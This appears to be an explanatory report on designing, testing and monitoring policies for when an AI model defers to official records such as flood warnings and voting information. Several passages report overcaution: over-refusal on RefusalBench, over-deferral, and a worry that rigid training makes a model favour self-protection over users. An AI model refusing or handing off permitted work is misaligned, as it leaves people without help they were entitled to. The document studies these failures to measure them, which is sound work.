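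Training affects every product built on the model, including those whose operators never thought about floods. But it is slow to change, so details such as an office's telephone number or a two-minute limit shouldn't be trained in. Training on a rigid rule can also change how the model behaves in other situations. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the user. They worry that the model would learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. Similarly, a model trained to send every flood question to a website might start handing off medical and legal questions that it could answer well.

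A developer can change a system prompt in minutes. However, each operator writes its own, and an airline's prompt may exclude weather questions altogether. The model may also fail to follow the prompt, as the failure of the disclosure instruction in Fadurudeen's tests suggests.

Software applies the same rule every time, and a developer can test it. A banner that isn't part of the generated text also survives a change of format like the one Google made in February, which is one reason States United recommends it. But software protects only the product it is in. Anthropic describes its banner as a feature of Claude.ai, so another company that builds a voting assistant on Claude should plan to add its own.

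The argument for relying on the model's judgement is that nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. Someone might write, "The water's gone brown and I can hear rocks moving." That message contains no word on the topic list, and a classifier trained on ordinary weather questions may miss it too, but a capable model could recognize the signs of a flash flood. Fixed rules may also show an alert card to a novelist who asks for help with a flood scene. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement for such reasons, and they consider needless caution a real drawback.

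The argument for fixed code is that a model's judgement varies. ChatGPT, for example, names the official site for one kind of voting question but omits it for most others, a pattern no voter could have predicted. A company also can't easily prove that a model will make the same choice tomorrow. Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules work best when errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical.

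Weather alerts meet that condition, so code should fetch and display the record. Judgement is more useful for noticing that a question needs a check and for explaining the alert afterwards. The policy above divides the work this way.

### Who is responsible for an error

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages after its chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the passenger could have found the correct policy through a link in the reply. The tribunal rejected both arguments.

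The case was a small claim and doesn't bind other courts. The airline also misdescribed its own policy, whereas an assistant that misstates a flood warning is misreporting another organization's information. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that linking to the official source protects it when the text above the link is wrong.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but its preamble excludes information. If a faulty assistant tells someone that there is no flood warning and they drown, lawyers could argue over whether the software or only the information was defective.

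A written policy can assign responsibility inside the system, whatever the courts decide. The issuer is responsible for what its record contains. States United makes this point about state election offices, which are legally responsible for the accuracy of what they publish. The company that runs the assistant should be responsible for choosing the source, fetching the record in time and showing it correctly, even if it rents the model from another company, because only it can see the whole process. A company that rents its model should also ask the supplier for notice of changes that could affect when the model calls a tool.

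The log helps to separate these responsibilities after an accident. If the entry for 5:30 p.m. lists ALDER-FF-2 and the user saw no card, the company's software failed. If the feed was current and complete but had no alert, the cause is more likely the office or its network. Without a log, the company has only the reply, and either failure could have produced the same wrong sentence.

The source register also needs a named owner, because neglected entries become outdated even when the code doesn't change. The owner should record the date whenever they check a feed or telephone number. The WMO's register of official issuers is a sensible starting point for alerts, but the company still has to add feed addresses and backups.

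Elections are one area where companies can share this work. Democracy Works collects voting locations, dates and deadlines from election officials and monitors them for changes, according to its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Its voting-location data is also free through a public API, so a researcher can compare an answer with the record the assistant should have used.

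Relying on one shared source has two weaknesses. Democracy Works covers elections that serve communities of more than 5,000 people, so a voter in a smaller town may get nothing about a local election, and the assistant should say so instead of answering from memory. And because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rely on Democracy Works, one wrong polling place in its data could appear in ChatGPT, on the site Claude's banner links to and in Google Search at the same time. A voter who compared them would not catch the error.

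## Testing a deferral policy

Under the weather policy for Alder Creek, the assistant responds to "What does a flash flood warning mean?" by asking "Where are you?" A test suite, a fixed set of cases with known correct results, would catch this fault on its first run. A suite can also be used to estimate how often an assistant gives false reassurance, but that takes far more cases.

### What goes into the suite

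Fadurudeen's replay study used live alerts, quiet days and places that the feed doesn't cover. A test of a deferral policy also needs questions that the assistant should answer itself. Without them, an assistant that hands off every question could get a perfect score.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Live alert | The house by the creek at 5:30 p.m. | A card with the current warning |
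| Quiet day | The same house a week later | "No flood alert in force", with the issuer, place and time |
| Uncovered place | A town with no entry in the source register | "I can't check flood alerts" for that town |
| No handoff needed | "What does a flash flood warning mean?" | A composed explanation |

The test alerts should be real and saved with every field. Fadurudeen's logger checked for alerts every ten minutes. A script then picked cases by hazard and severity, and listed any category it couldn't fill. This is better than filling the gaps with common alerts, which would hide that the set had none graded Extreme. For hazards too rare to record, a developer can edit a real alert and mark the case as artificial. The suite should also include broken feeds, such as one that has stopped updating or is missing its second page.

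The replay has to supply the recorded feed and set the software's clock to the time of the recording. An alert from August has expired by September, so software that reads the real time would treat every test case with an active alert as if it had none.

### Changing one fact at a time

Some faults show up only when a test pairs two nearly identical cases that should get different answers. These pairs use the first Alder Creek warning, and the expiry pair assumes that the office's Update never arrived.

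| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A cancellation arrives | House, 6:09 p.m.: warning card | House, 6:11 p.m.: no flood alert in force |
| The point crosses the polygon's edge | 39.15,-105.249: warning card | 39.15,-105.251: no alert at this point, with the map |
| The status becomes Test | Actual: warning card | Test: no flood alert in force |
| The record expires | House, 5:44 p.m.: warning card | House, 5:46 p.m.: the same card, marked out of date |

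An assistant passes one of these pairs only if it shows the card in the alert case and leaves it out in the quiet case. Always showing the card passes every alert case and never showing it passes every quiet case, but neither policy passes any pair.

The polygon pair shows another fault in the policy. The two points are about 170 metres apart. Someone just outside the edge should still see the map, but under the policy as written, the assistant tells them only that no alert is in force.

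Other pairs should differ only in an irrelevant detail, and the answer should stay the same. For example, a heat advisory 200 miles away should not affect the reply about the creek.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| False reassurance | Alert cases where the reply denies the alert or implies there is no hazard ÷ all alert cases |
| False alarm | Quiet cases where the reply raises a hazard ÷ all quiet cases |
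| Correct handoff | Cases where the user gets the right record ÷ all cases that need one |
| Over-deferral | Handoffs of questions the assistant should answer itself ÷ all such questions |
| Age of data shown | Time of display minus the feed's time stamp |
| Agreement with the record | Required fields shown correctly ÷ all required fields |
| Reach | Users who see the record ÷ users who need it |

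A developer should report these separately. About two-thirds of Fadurudeen's US cases had alerts, a much higher share than in an ordinary week, so one accuracy figure for the whole set would mean little. For data age, the 1% of replies with the oldest data matter more than the average, which barely changes if a feed freezes for an hour once a month.

A model can avoid false reassurance and still often disagree with the official severity grade. With alert data and a neutral prompt, Fadurudeen's model never gave false reassurance, but its severity grade matched the official one in only 53.0% of cases. With the production prompt, it matched in 86.7%.

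A policy can give fewer wrong answers just by answering fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues compare a cautious model, which attempts only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, with a bolder one, which attempts 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model gives far fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer right ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to answer, because the bolder model might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is surest about. To compare two classifiers fairly, a developer can adjust both until they hand off the same share of questions, then count the mistakes.

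### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an assistant handles n independent cases with no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Fadurudeen's production system gave 66 clean replies, so its false reassurance rate could still be as high as about 4.5%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that showing the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean cases. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Drug safety specialists use the same "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

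Fadurudeen gives a higher upper limit, 5.5%, for the same 66 replies because he used a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided bound is appropriate if the only question is whether the rate could be too high. The textbook formula based on the normal distribution is unsuitable for either, because it gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for any test with fewer than a few hundred cases.

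The word "independent" matters a great deal. If a weather office issues 30 messages about one storm, an assistant that misreads the first will probably misread the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the average number of cases per event and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take 3,000 clean cases from 100 storms, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 29 = 15.5, so the cases are worth only about 194 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1.5% instead of 0.1%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 100. Fadurudeen's 69 alert cases came from 59 separate events, so the correction there is small.

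Collecting 3,000 separate events would take nearly seven months at Fadurudeen's rate, though his computer was asleep for most of the time he was collecting. Only the parts of the policy where a model or classifier makes a choice, such as recognizing that a question needs a check, require that many events. The polygon test and the card are ordinary code, so a few dozen well-chosen cases can test them thoroughly.

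Well-chosen tests can also replace many ordinary ones. Kaur compares procedures by how sharply they separate a bad system from a good one. Suppose a bad system fails a chosen test 90% of the time and a good one 10%, while on ordinary prompts the bad system fails once in 1,000 and the good one once in 2,000. One pass on the chosen test is then as informative as about 4,400 passes on ordinary prompts. The cancellation pair is such a test, because software that ignores cancellations will fail it every time but might handle months of ordinary questions without a visible mistake.

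When comparing two versions of a policy on the same cases, only the cases where they differ are informative. If b cases fail only under the old version and c only under the new one, McNemar's test calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 is unlikely to be chance. Fadurudeen's disclosure instruction gives (|9 − 14| − 1)² / 23 = 0.70, far too small to show an effect. Adding alert data to the neutral prompt gives (26 − 1)² / 26 = 24.04.

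Detecting a small improvement takes a large test suite. If a developer tests two versions on separate sets of quiet cases, each set needs roughly 585 cases to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false alarms from 5% to 2%. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this calculation.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The policy's classifier threshold of 0.11 was calculated from assumed costs and error rates. Conformal methods instead choose a threshold using past cases with known answers, and they provide a mathematical guarantee about future cases.

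Suppose a developer has 2,000 past questions and knows which ones the assistant would have answered wrongly without the feed. The assistant hands off when the classifier's score is above the threshold and answers the question itself otherwise. The developer wants an error rate of at most 2%.

| Threshold | Answers composed | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.9% |
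| 0.05 | 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.11 | 1,200 | 8 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.20 | 1,400 | 15 | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.40 | 1,600 | 28 | 1.8% | 2.7% |

The simplest method is conformal risk control. In the form that *Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives, it picks the highest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) / (questions + 1) ≤ target

At 0.40 this is 29/2,001, or 1.4%, so the developer can use that threshold. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies the same method to decide when a language model should decline to answer. But the guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the assistant handed off. It also holds only on average, so an unlucky set of past questions could produce a threshold that is too high.

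Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer a stronger guarantee, which covers the error rate among the answers the assistant actually gives. Their method works like this:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
2. At each threshold, count the answers the assistant would compose and how many are wrong.
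3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. To keep the overall chance of a mistake at 5%, each of five candidates gets a 1% share, so each bound is a 99% bound.
4. Choose the highest threshold whose bound is within the target. If none is, report that the target is unattainable.

This method selects 0.20. The observed error rate at 0.40 is also below 2%, but its upper bound is not, so the low rate could be luck. A target of 0.3%, as for evacuation orders, would require at least about 1,500 composed answers with no errors.

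To set a target for false reassurance, the developer should also use only past questions asked while a warning was in force. If warnings are in force for only 2% of questions, an assistant that always replies "no warning" could meet a 3% error target across all questions without checking anything.

One score may not be enough either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes whether an answer is likely to be wrong from whether the question is answerable. For the models it tested, a threshold on answerability alone could not guarantee an error rate below 31%, so it recommends requiring a good score on both. A deferral policy could similarly require the model to be confident and the classifier to predict that live data isn't needed before the assistant answers without the feed.

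### When the storm season changes

These guarantees assume exchangeability, which roughly means that past and future questions are like random draws from the same pool. A new storm season breaks this assumption because people ask about tornadoes instead of coastal floods, use different words, and ask more often while an alert is in force.

That last change can do damage even if the classifier works as well as before. Suppose it misses 10% of the questions people ask during live alerts. If those questions make up 2% of all questions, the misses are 0.2% of the total. During a storm, questions asked during alerts might rise to 30% of the total, and the misses to 3%.

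In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well such thresholds work when conditions change. They set thresholds for a 10% error rate on two small language models that choose from fixed options, then tested each model 27 times under changed conditions. With a risk score trained on several signals of uncertainty, the error rate exceeded 10% in five tests of the smaller model and three of the larger. With only the model's highest probability as the score, it exceeded 10% in 15 tests of the smaller model and five of the larger.

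A stricter target can hide the problem. When Saeed and colleagues set a target of 5%, their full system always stayed within it on the smaller model, but only because it declined every question.

Saeed and colleagues had calibration data from both familiar and changed conditions. Using the stricter of the two resulting thresholds worked best, with three and two failures in 27. On the larger model, it also cut the share of questions answered from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed the stricter threshold's advantage only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. For alerts, it suggests that a developer could keep past questions from each season, calculate a threshold for each season, and use the strictest.

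### Rewordings and repeats

Someone who asks "Is there a flood warning?" and someone who asks "Is it OK to sleep by the creek tonight?" need the same record. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models for this kind of consistency across close variants, using 544 easy prompts in families of four. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across every repeat and every variant.

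The drop would probably be different for alerts, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the arithmetic applies to any assistant. If an assistant shows the right card 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, then when four people each ask in their own words, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of them won't get the right card.

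A family of tests for Alder Creek could include the two questions above, a version with spelling mistakes, one in Spanish, and "The creek looks high. Should I move the car?" The family passes only if every version leads to the same record on every run.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) gives an idea of how many times to run each prompt. The study put each safety prompt to a small Llama model 20 times and recorded whether the model refused. A single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs did so for 95%. A majority vote is the wrong standard for a flood warning, though, because it would pass a question that gets the right card in only 19 runs out of 20, a 5% failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a single prompt's failure rate stabilize after about 20–50 runs. Repeat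 runs of the same prompt don't count as extra independent cases in the rule of three.

### Existing benchmarks of abstention and refusal

AbstentionBench, a public test of whether models decline to answer when they should, has 20 datasets and covers outdated information and false premises, according to *TIAR* (2026). It measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, and precision, the share of its refusals that were justified. For a deferral policy, recall is the share of necessary handoffs that the assistant made, and precision is the share of its handoffs that were necessary.

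AbstentionBench combines precision and recall into an F1 score, which is a poor measure of a deferral policy because it weights them equally. A policy with 99% recall and 50% precision hands off too often, and one with 50% recall and 99% precision misses half of the questions that needed an official record, yet both have an F1 score of 66%.

Over-refusal tests measure the opposite error. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave identical biology prompts to many models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused harmless requests more often than borderline ones (57.9% against 51.9%). These figures can't predict how often a model will over-defer on weather questions, but the spread is wide enough that a company switching to a new model should rerun its over-deferral tests before release.

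Neither benchmark checks whether the user ends up with the right official record, so a developer still needs a separate suite for that.

### Checking the grader

Code can grade most of a card by comparing its fields with the stored record. The model's own sentences are harder to grade, and many developers use a second model to do it. The automated grader in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time, which is too low for measuring rare errors.

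Suppose 10 replies in 1,000 are false reassurances. A much better grader catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 replies. The measured rate is then 2.9% instead of 1%, and most of the flags are wrong. People can remove the wrong flags by reading all 29 flagged replies, but they will still miss the false reassurance among the 971 unflagged ones. If the suite has only a few hundred alert cases, it is simpler to read every reply, as Fadurudeen did with 342.

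His study also shows how a faulty measure can mislead. A 16-case pilot found no false reassurance when the model was told to disclose that it couldn't see alerts, but the full study later found a rate of 44.9%. Fadurudeen blames the small sample. But if the true rate had been 44.9%, the chance of finding no false reassurance in 16 cases would have been less than one in 10,000, so the pilot's cases or its way of counting must also have been at fault. A report of zero failures is only as reliable as the method used to look for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials that report no side effects.

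Two people should label the replies separately, using definitions written before the test and without knowing which version of the policy produced each reply. Fadurudeen had no second rater and plans to add one.

### Monitoring after launch

A test suite can show that the card appears, but measuring whether anyone opens a link or calls the number beneath it requires real users. The age of the data and the rate of feed failures also depend on real traffic, especially during storms.

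Monitoring can detect when the questions have changed enough to weaken the threshold. Saeed and colleagues tested several detectors on simulated streams of questions. When the questions looked the same but the mix of correct answers changed, detectors based on the model's confidence or on the content of the questions caught at most 1% of the changes. A detector that counted how often the model chose each answer caught 95–99% of them, after about 36 questions, but also raised a false alarm in 6–10% of unchanged streams. An assistant could similarly track the share of questions that the classifier marks as needing an alert check, and use a stricter threshold when that share jumps.

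A stricter threshold helps only partly. In Saeed and colleagues' hardest example, switching to one after an alarm cut the share of streams that exceeded the target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, and from 100% to 84% for the larger.

The best check on false reassurance is an audit after each storm. By then the official record shows which alerts were in force, where and when. The developer can compare this record with the log and count the people in the affected area who asked a relevant question but never saw the warning. This measures the error on real users' questions, which no test suite can fully imitate.

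The Alder Creek policy doesn't yet allow such an audit. The assistant logs only the questions that trigger a check, so the log omits those it should have checked but didn't. The developer could log a random sample of unchecked questions, with the time, the classifier's score and the name of the area. Someone would have to read the questions to judge which needed a check, so the company would have to store some private messages for a few days and tell users that it does.
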